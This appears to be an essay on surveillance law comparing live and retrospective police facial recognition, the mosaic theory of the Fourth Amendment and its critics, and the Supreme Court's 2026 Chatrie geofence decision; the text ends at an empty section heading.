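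Bias in facial recognition may not last. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an Idemia algorithm, intended for a new national service, found every correct match and returned no false ones at a range of thresholds, for all groups. The Home Office plans to offer police a new retrospective algorithm from 2027. If it performs as well on poor footage as on good photographs, accuracy will matter much less to the choice between live and retrospective use, which will then depend mainly on the arguments about surveillance.

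### The record of live use

London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, according to POST. Ten were false, or about one in 200 alerts and one in 300,000 faces scanned. The alerts led to 962 arrests. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, that officers did not stop four of them, and that no false alert led to an arrest. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the proportion who were Black depends partly on who walked past the cameras. A later statement, Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year.

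If the watch lists averaged 15,000 people, ten errors in three million faces would mean about one false match per 4.5 billion comparisons. Live use in London therefore had a lower false match rate than the hypothetical one, while retrospective use of the national database probably had a much higher one.

A true alert means only that the software recognised the right person. Fewer than half of the Metropolitan Police's true alerts led to an arrest. Police also put people on watch lists to check that they are obeying court orders. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in London, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. A low error rate will do little to reassure critics who care about the scale of surveillance as well as its accuracy.

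The figures come from the force that operates the cameras, and other forces may do worse. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused live deployments after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias. CDT Europe cites a mistaken arrest at the 2017 carnival. SC Media mentions a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Campaigners cite his case against live use, but SC Media does not specify which kind of system made the match.

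Still, the evidence goes against the third premise in its simple form. Police have had less time to correct errors in live use, but the better-documented failures to check results come from retrospective use.

### Gikay's case against a full ban

Gikay reaches the opposite conclusion to CDT Europe and EDRi. If live and retrospective use are similar, a lawmaker can restrict both heavily or permit both under conditions. EDRi would ban all remote biometric identification in public places by anyone, live or retrospective. Gikay, writing in 2022 while the AI Act was still a draft, called a categorical ban on live use unsound and defended the draft's approach, which allowed live use for listed purposes with independent authorisation. He conceded that live use could cause more significant harm than retrospective use, such as missed flights, false arrests and distressing interrogations.

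He argues that cameras are already everywhere, so limited live use would add little to the infrastructure of surveillance. This is true of the hardware, but software that names everyone in view changes what existing cameras can do. He also finds it inconsistent to fear limited police use while tolerating technology companies that know almost everything about their customers. A critic could accept the inconsistency and conclude that companies need stricter rules too. The comparison is also imperfect because companies cannot arrest people.

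His stronger argument is for what he calls incrementalism, in which lawmakers adjust existing law as evidence of actual harm appears instead of starting with the strictest rule. In 2023 he wrote that British police had used the technology for seven years without one wrongful arrest. CDT Europe's carnival case is a counterexample, if its account is right, but the later London figures support his broader claim that police can keep errors in live use rare. He proposes regulating watch lists and limiting the place, time and context of deployments. The UK government's plans of November 2026 resemble this approach, and include an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice, and a law confining use to cases where officers believe that wanted people could be in the area.

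However, incrementalism can miss deterrence, because a person who decides not to attend a meeting leaves no record. Lawmakers who wait for evidence of harm will learn about errors such as wrongful arrests, which do leave a record, long before they learn about deterrence, if they ever do.

The evidence of benefit is also less clear than the arrest totals suggest. Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but a before-and-after comparison of one area cannot show how much the cameras contributed. Some of Gikay's own examples involve retrospective use. In New York, police used a security camera to identify a man who had left rice cookers in a subway station, causing an evacuation. In London, police identified 149 suspected shoplifters from still images.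 These cases show that face recognition helps police, but not that police need to use it live.

### Three hard cases for a time-based line

It is easy to tell a match made in two seconds from one made three weeks later, so the fourth premise holds for most police work. It fails in borderline cases. Gikay warns that terms such as "significant delay" involve subjective judgement, which could cause practical problems.

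Suppose the example city's software holds each image for ten minutes before comparing it with the watch list. On an ordinary street, a walker would be about 800 metres away by then and would probably have left the camera's location. In a stadium, the same person would still be in their seat. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, the same software could therefore be retrospective on the street and live in the stadium. The Act's clause against minor delays would probably cover both uses if the city had added the delay to escape the ban.

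The ten-minute delay does not protect the crowd, since the software still scans everyone. But it would address the worry about hasty errors, another reason for the ban, if two officers used the time to check each match. A law that treats every short delay as evasion discourages this precaution when it should encourage it.

If the software compares all the previous day's faces with the watch list overnight, the search is clearly retrospective. A rule based on timing is therefore easy to apply, but it gives a poor result. The software scans the same people against the same list, and at 50,000 faces it produces the same 0.75 expected false matches. Police lose only the chance to intercept someone on the spot, and they get a record of where each wanted person went the day before. Under a rule based only on timing, a force could keep its whole programme by running it a few hours later.

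Police can use a stored profile to set up a live alert. For example, software reviews a month of recordings and finds that an unknown man attended three demonstrations and takes the same train every Tuesday evening. Police add his face to a watch list. The next Tuesday, a camera at the station recognises him and an officer stops him. The live step takes seconds and looks for one face in one place. Nearly everything police learned about him came from the recordings.

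The EU's ban would prevent this live alert unless an exception applied, and attending demonstrations does not fall under the exception for serious crimes. But police hardly need the alert, because an officer who knows the man's face and his train can wait on the platform. Protecting him would therefore depend on limits on searching stored footage, which a rule aimed at live use does not include.

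Something similar happened in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). As Tracol describes the case, Moscow police used facial recognition to identify a protester and later to locate and arrest him in the underground. Simmler and Canova's *Facial recognition technology in law enforcement* reports that police identified him by analysing security footage and images from social media. That search was retrospective, but police then used live recognition to find him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life.

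Simmler and Canova propose assessing how each step of such an investigation affects fundamental rights, from collecting the images to analysing them to police using the result. This fits the case of the man on the Tuesday train better than a timing rule does, because an assessor would have to examine the month of recordings as well as the alert. But an assessor who examines each step separately could find them all acceptable, as each sighting of the man was, and never consider what police learned from the sightings together.

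## The mosaic theory and its critics

The mosaic theory lets courts close that gap by treating the sightings together as a search, even though no single sighting is one. The law professor Orin Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, recalls coining the name on the day in 2010 when a federal appeals court first applied the idea to police tracking. He thinks courts should reject the theory. The image of a mosaic had already helped the US government defend its own secrets in the 1970s.

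### Secrets made of harmless pieces

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected their international calls and cables without warrants. The agency had run two such programmes. Other agencies had given it the names of about 1,200 Americans, and its computers had picked out messages that mentioned them. It had then sent those agencies about 2,000 reports.

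To win, the plaintiffs had to prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny it. The plaintiffs argued that a yes or no could not hurt national security, since it would disclose neither the messages nor the methods. The court called this naive. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare those who had been intercepted with those who had not, and work out which circuits the agency monitored. Intelligence gathering, the judges wrote, was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. They upheld the secrecy claim for both programmes.

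The D.C. Circuit quoted *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), in which another appeals court had observed that an item may look trivial to an outsider but matter greatly to someone who knows the wider context, and that judges are poorly equipped to tell which items matter. The D.C. Circuit therefore gave the executive "utmost deference" and asked only whether there was a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. In secrecy cases, then, judges left it to the agency to decide how many items together reveal something important. Judges who apply the same idea against the police have no agency to defer to, so they must decide this themselves.

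The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers behind MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The justices let the agency withhold even the institutions' names, because an informed reader who knew where the work took place could often deduce who had done it.

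Officials took the danger seriously. Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit later recalled in an opinion that the director of the FBI had published an article on mosaic theory in 1982 that described a test called "Operation Mosaic". Officials also used the technique. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* described a new intelligence centre that would piece together foreign media reports and even slogans on T-shirts, while government lawyers invoked the mosaic theory to stop adversaries from doing the same with American records.

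The idea could also protect private people. The Department of Justice reported that in 1982 a district court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of each prescription drug it had supplied to the office of Congress's physician. The list named no patients, but the court found that someone who knew what each drug treats could use the totals to learn intimate facts about the patients. The case was on appeal at the time of the report.

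### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court took up this concern for private people in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, the bureau's compiled list of his arrests, charges and convictions. Such events are usually on public record somewhere, but the justices held that the FBI could refuse because releasing the list could reasonably be expected to invade his privacy. They saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

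The Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection that records have because they are scattered. That protection depends on the effort it takes to find them, so it shrinks as searching gets easier. Anyone has always been free to stand at a junction and write down number plates, but doing by hand what the example city's 200 cameras do would take 600 people a day working eight-hour shifts, who would then have to sort their notes by car.

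The ruling's admirers tend to overlook that it protected Medico from journalists but not from the FBI, which had already compiled the list and kept it. The justices were interpreting an exception in a disclosure statute and did not decide whether the government itself may combine the information it holds.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the law professor Daniel Solove classed aggregation, the combining of facts about a person, as a harm distinct from surveillance, which is a way of collecting information, and from disclosure, which is a way of spreading it. People give out facts about themselves in separate places and expect each to stay roughly there. Someone who combines those facts learns things that these people never chose to tell anyone. Solove also pointed to distortion, because others make decisions from compiled profiles that are often incomplete and lack context. A woman who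 parks near a kidney clinic three days a week may be its receptionist, and a profile that marks her as a patient also harms her.

If Solove is right that the harm comes from joining the facts, it makes little difference whether the software joins them within a second or a year later. His account of harm gives a legislator a reason to regulate Use C, but it is not precise enough for a judge who must decide whether one officer's query was a search.

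### From a beeper to 28 days of GPS

In *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, the limits on surveillance came largely from the technology. The beeper gave only a direction, and officers had to stay close behind with a receiver, so the justices could treat it as an aid to ordinary tailing.

The more sweeping surveillance on which they had reserved judgment reached the D.C. Circuit in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). A narcotics task force suspected Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in Washington, and his manager, Lawrence Maynard, of running a cocaine ring. Agents obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and inside the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days the device reported the Jeep's position every seven seconds whenever it moved, to within about 15 to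 30 metres, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The data showed Jones visiting a house where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge excluded the readings from Jones's garage and admitted the rest under *Knotts*, and a jury convicted him.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that *Knotts* covered one journey, while agents had followed Jones for a month. Passers-by could see any single trip, but the chance that a stranger would see all of them was "essentially nil", so Jones had not exposed his movements as a whole to the public. Agents could also learn more from the trips together than from each one separately. A visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but an observer can infer more if she visits a baby supply shop a few weeks later. Only someone who sees every journey can notice that a person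 has stopped going to church. Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee* as precedent.

The Supreme Court affirmed the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but for a simpler reason. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that physically attaching a device to the Jeep to gather information was a search. He did not decide whether collecting the month's data was itself a search, a question that two concurring opinions addressed.

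Justice Alito, writing for four justices, observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because long surveillance was difficult, costly and therefore rare. He would have held that short-term monitoring on public streets is not a search, while longer GPS monitoring is one "in investigations of most offenses". He did not say exactly when monitoring becomes a search, but thought the agents had surely passed that point before four weeks. Justice Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will". Five of the nine justices thus supported some version of Ginsburg's idea without making it law. *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012), posted on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy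 on the day of the decision, called the theory "revolutionary". Prosecutors retried Jones without the GPS data, the jury deadlocked, and he accepted a plea deal for 15 years.

### The argument, premise by premise

In *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron define the mosaic theory as the view that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "certain quantities of information" without having one in the individual parts.

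1. One sighting of a person in public is not a search.
2. A long series of sightings reveals habits, beliefs and relationships that no single sighting reveals.
3. People reasonably expect that nobody will assemble such a series about them.
4. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.
5. Courts should apply that test to the series as a whole, and not only to each act in it.
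6. Therefore a series of acts can be a search although no act in it is one.

Premise 1 comes from *Knotts* and premise 4 from *Katz*, so the dispute is mostly about the other three. Writers on both sides often conflate three claims that support those premises: that more data is worse, that the whole reveals what no part does, and that the whole should count as one act.

Collecting more data can invade privacy more without revealing anything new in combination. Police who open 100 of a man's letters invade his privacy more than police who open one, but opening any letter is already a search, so the mosaic theory isn't needed to show that it is one. On the other hand, a few facts can reveal a lot when combined. Ginsburg's example of the gynaecologist and the baby shop needs only two sightings, whereas 180 sightings of a commuter who drives the same road every day may reveal little after the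 first week. A rule that counts days or sightings therefore measures the amount of data, which is only a rough guide to what the data reveals.

Whether to count the whole as one act is a question about law, not information. Kerr accepts that combining many facts about a suspect can expose intimate details of his life. But he replies that this has always counted as good police work under the law, since detectives assemble lawful observations until they have probable cause for a warrant. He therefore accepts premise 2 but denies that premise 5 follows from it.

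Judge Sentelle, dissenting when the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, argued that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero" (quoted in Lawfare). That follows only if expectations of privacy add up like numbers. Nobody has an expectation of privacy in the letter K, but people do have one in a password made up of such characters. (The mathematics of combination shows more exactly when a whole carries information that its parts lack.) Sentelle's objection does show that premise 5 needs its own argument, because a court that looks only at single trips will find no expectation of privacy in any of them.

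The law does sometimes judge a series of acts as a unit, so adding up lawful acts is not foreign to legal thinking. Courts have ordered photographers and reporters to stop following people in public where no single approach was unlawful but the persistence amounted to harassment. The victims in those cases noticed the conduct, so the cases support premise 5 only by analogy.

*Escaping Fourth Amendment Doctrine After Jones* (2012), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes premises 3 and 4 of the argument. It calls the reasonable-expectation test "confusing" and "unworkable" on the ground that the Fourth Amendment concerns whether the government acted reasonably, not whether a person was reasonable to want privacy. A court that agreed would have to find a different basis for the mosaic theory.

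### Kerr's questions

Kerr's main objection is practical. Judges traditionally examine each step of an investigation separately, which he calls the sequential approach. If an officer in an apartment moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers the moving and the writing separately. The rules on warrants, reasonableness and remedies are all based on the idea that a search is a distinct event with a place and a time. If courts evaluated an aggregate of steps instead, they would have to work out all of these rules again.

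Judges would need a standard, and the three opinions in favour of the theory each proposed a different one. Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have seen, Alito asked what society expects police to do in a case of this type, and Sotomayor asked how easily the government could learn about a person's private life. Use B is probably a search on Ginsburg's test, since no stranger would watch six junctions for a month. On Alito's test, the answer may depend on whether the driver is suspected of shoplifting or terrorism. Scalia objected that no precedent makes the existence of a search depend on the crime under investigation. Sotomayor's test depends on how much the six locations disclose, which an officer cannot know before looking.

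It is also unclear which stage of surveillance counts. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated how police acquire information and left them free to analyse whatever they lawfully hold. Alito wrote of police who "monitor and catalogue" movements, and Sotomayor wrote of movements that the government records and aggregates. These verbs describe analysis as well as collection. Kerr asks whether a mosaic exists if police collect the pieces but never combine them, or if a private company collects the pieces and police only combine them. The answer would decide the legal status of Use C, in which the city only combines pieces it already holds.

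Kerr also raises the problem of how to group surveillance. He supposes, for argument's sake, that seven days of GPS monitoring count as a search. A device might record for one hour a day over 28 days, which could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. Police might track someone for five days, give up, and track him for three more days several years later. State officers might watch a suspect for five days and federal officers for another five. Six days of GPS, three days of phone records and one day of tailing could count as ten days or as six. One suspect may hardly use his car while another drives for hours, so the same week of monitoring reveals very different amounts about them.

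A court that found a mosaic search would next have to decide what makes it reasonable. Warrants must describe the place to search, and a mosaic search covers no single place. They also require probable cause, but it is not obvious what investigators would need probable cause to believe. In 2011 a federal magistrate in Maryland refused to let investigators track a fugitive's phone. They had shown that tracking would help find him, but the magistrate thought they had to show that his location was itself evidence of a crime.

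The last difficulty is the remedy. If police monitor a car for ten days and the limit is seven, a court could exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. If officers saw a crime on day two, they had not yet conducted a search, but that day's monitoring later became part of one. Kerr mentions a case in which three heroin traffickers shared three cars, one of which police tracked for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. It is hard to say which of the men could object to which tracking. Courts might also refuse to exclude any evidence, reasoning that officers acted in good faith if nobody could have told them what the limit was.

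Kerr makes three arguments against the theory. First, courts move slowly, so by the time they had answered his questions for one technology, police would be using another. Second, tests that depend on what people expect are a poor guide to hidden surveillance, because most people don't know what police do. Under such a test, a popular television drama about high-tech detectives could reduce everyone's constitutional protection. Third, legislators may lose interest if courts seem to be handling the problem. Congress passed statutes protecting bank records and dialled numbers after the Supreme Court refused to do so in *Miller* and *Smith*. Kerr admits that his fear about legislators is only a prediction.

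These objections are strongest against judges who would build the theory case by case, and much weaker against a legislature. Kerr himself writes that Congress can draw arbitrary lines, hold hearings and correct its mistakes. Virginia's 21-day limit on storing plate data is arbitrary in this sense, but it is clear to officers. Someone who agrees with Kerr's whole article can therefore still favour a statute on combined analysis, although its drafters would have to answer his questions about grouping and remedies in advance.

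Kerr accepts that courts should tighten Fourth Amendment rules when technology gives police much greater power, a process he calls equilibrium-adjustment. His model is *Katz*, in which the justices brought all bugging of phone booths under the Fourth Amendment, however long it lasted. Kerr argues that if GPS tracking has upset the balance, the Court should overrule *Knotts* and treat all GPS tracking as a search.

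### Judging the technology

An early reply to Kerr from the Cato Institute granted that his objections were forceful but concluded that some shift towards a mosaic view would be necessary. It compared this shift with the twentieth-century move away from a Fourth Amendment that protected only property. Kerr takes *Katz* to show that courts can respond to technology without aggregating anything, while his critic takes the same case to show that they sometimes have to change the basic unit of analysis.

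The most developed alternative comes from Gray and Citron (2013), in *The Right to Quantitative Privacy*. They share the mosaic theorists' aim and give up premise 5. A court, in their view, should not ask how much police gathered about one suspect. It should ask whether the technology could support broad and indiscriminate surveillance if officers were free to use it as they liked. They propose three factors:

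- the inherent scope of what the technology can observe;
- its scale, and how easily police could extend it;
- the cost of installing and running it.

If the technology qualifies, every use of it, even a brief one, is a search, and the government must show that the use is reasonable. Otherwise the Fourth Amendment places no limit on it, however much police learn about one person.

This approach resolves most of Kerr's puzzles about grouping. Courts do not have to count days, add up methods or combine two agencies' investigations. A court classifies GPS tracking once and that classification applies in later cases, whereas every mosaic is different. *Knotts* can stand, because a beeper that officers must follow by car cannot monitor a whole city. The seriousness of the crime cannot determine whether police searched, but it can help determine whether the search was reasonable. A judge might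 therefore approve a month of tracking for the head of a drug conspiracy and refuse it for someone who occasionally speeds.

Police would not necessarily need a warrant for each search, either. Gray and Citron suggest that Congress could write special rules, as it did for wiretaps, or that police could negotiate controls with civil liberties groups under a court's supervision. One of their test cases, New York's Domain Awareness System, resembles the example city's Use C. It combined video from 3,000 public and private cameras, licence plate images, and government and private databases. They considered its retention limits and audit logs a promising start. They were more critical of the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records because they thought no restriction on access could excuse collecting so much irrelevant data.

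The proposal has drawbacks. In the example city, even Use A, the alert about a stolen car, would be a search, because the cameras that produce it also record everybody else. Gray and Citron could answer that light conditions would make such an alert reasonable, but that moves the difficult line-drawing from the definition of a search to the conditions for one. They accept that close cases will remain but argue that there will be fewer. The proposal also does not cover some mosaics. Twenty detectives who followed a journalist for a month could assemble the same picture as a tracker, but under this test they would not have conducted a search. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor who supports the mosaic theory, would cover human surveillance too, and has drafted a statute with limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours.

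The deepest problem may be deciding what counts as one technology. A plate camera, a shopping database and a name-matching program are each unremarkable, and only the combined system can profile a city. A court that examined the components one by one would repeat the mistake the mosaic theory was supposed to correct, which was judging each observation separately. Gray and Citron avoid this by treating New York's whole system as the technology, and they recommend judging by function when police make small changes to escape a rule. That is sensible, but it is still a form of aggregation.

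Kerr's article raises another objection by quoting an older Supreme Court case about a beeper, in which the Court said it had "never held that potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy constitute searches". Gray and Citron's test partly avoids this objection, because a search still requires an actual use of the technology, and the technology's potential only determines how the law classifies that use. Even so, the test protects the driver of the stolen car because of what police could do to other people.

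Kerr and his critics both think a technique should count as a search either always or never. They disagree about whether courts should decide this by what a step exposes or by what a machine makes possible.

### Carpenter and the Baltimore planes

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the justices had to choose an approach. As the Supreme Court later summarised the case, police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of location records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter. A phone creates such a record each time it connects to a cell site. The records were less precise than the GPS data in *Jones*, placing him about 101 times a day within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, but they still put him near a robbery when it happened.

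The majority held that obtaining the records was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements", which is the language of the *Jones* concurrences. Several of its reasons are closer to Gray and Citron's. People leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Tracking by phone records is cheap and easy, and it covers everyone, not only people under investigation.

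With a GPS tracker, officers must decide in advance whom to follow. With stored phone records, they can pick a person afterwards and reconstruct where he went. The majority in *Carpenter* also held this power to "travel back in time" against the government, so the case is strong authority against the idea that surveillance becomes milder once the data is old. The EU's legislators, by contrast, reserved their strictest rule for live identification.

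The majority left Kerr's question about duration open, deciding the case on seven days and declining to say whether a shorter period would be exempt. The Court did not settle this for phone location records until 2026, when it held that short periods are not exempt either. The earlier ruling also did not extend to ordinary tools such as security cameras, so it left open the status of the example city's stored sightings.

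The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit considered how far this reasoning extends in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Community activists sued after Baltimore hired a company to fly camera planes over the city during the day and photograph most of it about once a second. Each person appeared as a dot too small to recognise. The company stored the images for 45 days, and after a serious crime its analysts could follow the dots at the scene backwards and forwards in time.

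The full appeals court held that accessing the images was a search, disagreeing with a trial judge who had sided with the city. The city had a good argument that the programme differed from *Carpenter*, because no image identified anybody and analysts lost each dot every evening when the planes stopped flying. But most people start and end the day at home, so a dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably somebody who lives there. Police could also compare a dot's track with ground-level cameras and licence plate readers. The majority therefore judged the programme by what analysts could deduce from the images together with everything else police had.

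## What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that obtaining two hours of Okello Chatrie's phone location records could not be a search because the period was so short, far less than the 28 days of GPS data in *Jones*. One reason was that police had picked those two hours out of a database that recorded almost everywhere its users went.

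### From 19 phones to three names

On 20 May 2019 a gunman stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and security footage placed him at the corner of a neighbouring church beforehand, apparently talking on a phone, but police learned nothing more. In June a magistrate issued a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside a virtual boundary at a given time. Police sent it to Google, whose Location History service recorded the phone locations of more than 500 million users about every two minutes.

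The boundary was a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google first produced anonymous records for all 19 phones inside it between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m., half an hour either side of the robbery. It then supplied two hours of anonymous records for nine of those phones, both inside and outside the circle. Finally, it named the users of three. One was Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

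The officers had originally asked for the longer records and the account details of all 19 users. As Justice Jackson pointed out, nothing in the warrant stopped them, and they shortened the list only because Google insisted.

The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty, kept his right to appeal that ruling, and was sentenced to 141 months, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). A panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search because he had voluntarily exposed the data to Google. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed in a one-sentence decision.

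The Supreme Court reversed course by six votes to three, with several separate opinions.

| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Kagan, Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Jackson | A search, because people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location |
| Jackson and Sotomayor, in addition | The warrant was also defective |
| Gorsuch | A search, because the records were Chatrie's property |
| Alito | Not a search, and the Court should not have taken the case |
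| Thomas | The Court should not have taken the case |
| Barrett | Not a search, but the Court was right to take the case |

Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent about whether to hear the case. Only Alito and Barrett stated that police had not conducted a search.

### Why the majority found a search

Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, started from *Carpenter* and found Google's records far more precise than the phone company's in that case. Google's records placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, while the smallest area in the *Carpenter* records was about 250 times as large as a circle with that radius. Google's service typically logged 720 positions a day, about seven times as many as the phone company had. Google could also estimate height, so it could tell a visit to a doctor on the first floor from one to a flat on the tenth.

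She then took up the *Carpenter* majority's concern that police could look back at a person's past movements, and extended it to places. Police need not decide in advance to watch a bank, a protest march or a private house, because Google's records already show who was there. The records were also more personal than a phone company's. People used them to look up a restaurant they had liked or the date of a visit to a friend, and could edit them, much like a journal.

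The government mainly responded that two hours of location data reveal little. It noted that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why somebody went. Kagan replied that people may reasonably want to hide even one trip, for example to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Police could also pick such a place, or a gun show or a political rally, and find out who had been there.

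Her broader reply was that the Fourth Amendment can apply before an intrusion "goes too far", a test she borrowed from the law on when regulation of property requires compensation. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the phone booth case, agents had obtained only 18 minutes of recordings.

She argued that this reasoning applied with more force to a database that covers everything. Police who can look at all of someone's movements do not intrude less just because hindsight lets them pick the few hours they want. She called this ability "a practical benefit to the government" and compared the database to a "virtual panopticon", a reference to a prison design that lets guards watch every inmate.

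The government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers cannot know beforehand what surveillance will turn up. In this case, for example, the records for three of the nine phones included trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Courts therefore have to decide at the outset whether surveillance is a search. As a 1948 decision put it, a search is "good or bad when it starts".

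The remaining issue was the third-party doctrine. *Carpenter* had refused to apply it to records that a phone generates automatically, but Chatrie had switched Location History on, and the government estimated that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan thought this consent meant little. Google prompted users repeatedly and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but the prompt didn't say how often or how precisely Google would track them. The service kept running even if users deleted the app that had prompted them to turn it on. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email and storing photographs, involves some consent of this kind.

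The government also suggested at oral argument that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of users had enabled the service. Kagan considered this threshold unworkable too, because neither users nor officers could tell in advance which services were popular enough to qualify for protection.

### Retrospective access in American and European law

In Kagan's opinion, the power to search stored records is a reason to protect people. Under the EU's AI Act, police face a set of conditions instead of a near-total ban when footage is stored. The two give opposite weight to storage, though they cannot be compared directly, since *Chatrie* interprets a constitution and concerns phone records, while the Act's identification rules concern faces and bodies and operate alongside European data protection law. The European legislators considered that police who wait lose the chance to intervene at once,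 while the American majority considered that police can choose a person, place and time after learning which ones matter.

The difference is widest where police do not yet have a suspect. Even once Article 26(10) of the Act applies, a European force with a clear picture of the Midlothian robber could run his face through a database of stored photographs without asking a judge. The geofence warrant was also meant to identify an unknown robber, and the American majority held that obtaining the location records was a search, which normally requires a warrant. The gap is narrower for known suspects, because European police will need authorisation to trace them through recordings. Using facial recognition to identify all 19 people near the credit union would also be hard to defend under the Act's strict-necessity limit.

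The reasoning in *Chatrie*, though, does not treat searches of stored data more strictly than live tracking. Justice Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade Chatrie's privacy when an officer who tailed him for two hours would not. On the majority's reasoning, an officer would have had to choose Chatrie before the robbery, when nobody had any reason to, whereas Google had recorded him along with everybody else. Police could use that coverage after the robbery because Google had stored the data. But a system that followed every phone in a city live would cover just as many people, and nothing in Kagan's argument suggests that it should be treated more leniently. She cited the GPS tracker in *Jones*, which reported a car's movements as they happened, as surveillance that five justices had already considered a search.

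### What is left of the mosaic theory

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may be the "practical end" of the mosaic theory, because judges have struggled to say how much data is too much and two hours is now enough. The reference to two hours is slightly off, because the majority held that there is no lower limit for phone location records.

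In footnote 9, Kagan listed the questions that a limit would raise, which are similar to Kerr's puzzles about grouping. If the limit were six hours, for example, an officer might request the records from 6 a.m. to noon and then those from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and it would be unclear whether the second request began a new six-hour period. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government, arguing that there had probably been no search because Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. But it also urged the justices not to rely on the short period. The majority agreed with Kerr about duration but not about the outcome.

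For phone location records, the decision replaces the mosaic theory's method. Judges no longer have to add up individually lawful acts, because obtaining any of the records is itself a search. The Court's reasoning still reflects the theory's concern about what records reveal in combination. Two hours of records matter partly because the other hours are there too, and Google had compiled them all before police asked for any. This approach is close to Gray and Citron's proposal to judge the technology rather than the amount of data police gather with it, but Kagan did not announce a general test for sorting technologies.

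Kerr's objection that a potential invasion of privacy is not a search could be raised against Kagan's argument from the database's reach. Kerr drew it from a beeper case, *United States v. Karo* (1984), which Kagan cites on the privacy of the home without discussing its remark about potential invasions. Gray and Citron's answer would also work for her, since police did obtain Chatrie's records. On this reading, neither Google's storage of the records nor the possibility that police might ask for them was a government search.

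Matthew Tokson, a law professor who welcomes the result, thinks the majority said too much about duration. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), he agrees that duration should not matter when police can look back over people's whole lives. But he writes that an officer may photograph a house from the pavement, while watching it for months with a hidden camera on a utility pole may be different. A judge who refuses to consider duration would have to treat both alike or find another way to distinguish them.

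He is right that *Chatrie* does not remove this problem. Its approach works for phone records because the majority called even the briefest access a search. But when a single observation is plainly lawful, as with one photograph of a car on a public road, judges must either count observations or decide that the whole system is different in kind from a single camera. Kagan left that choice open by distinguishing *Knotts*, the beeper case, partly because it involved only public roads.

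#### Judging a search before anyone knows the result

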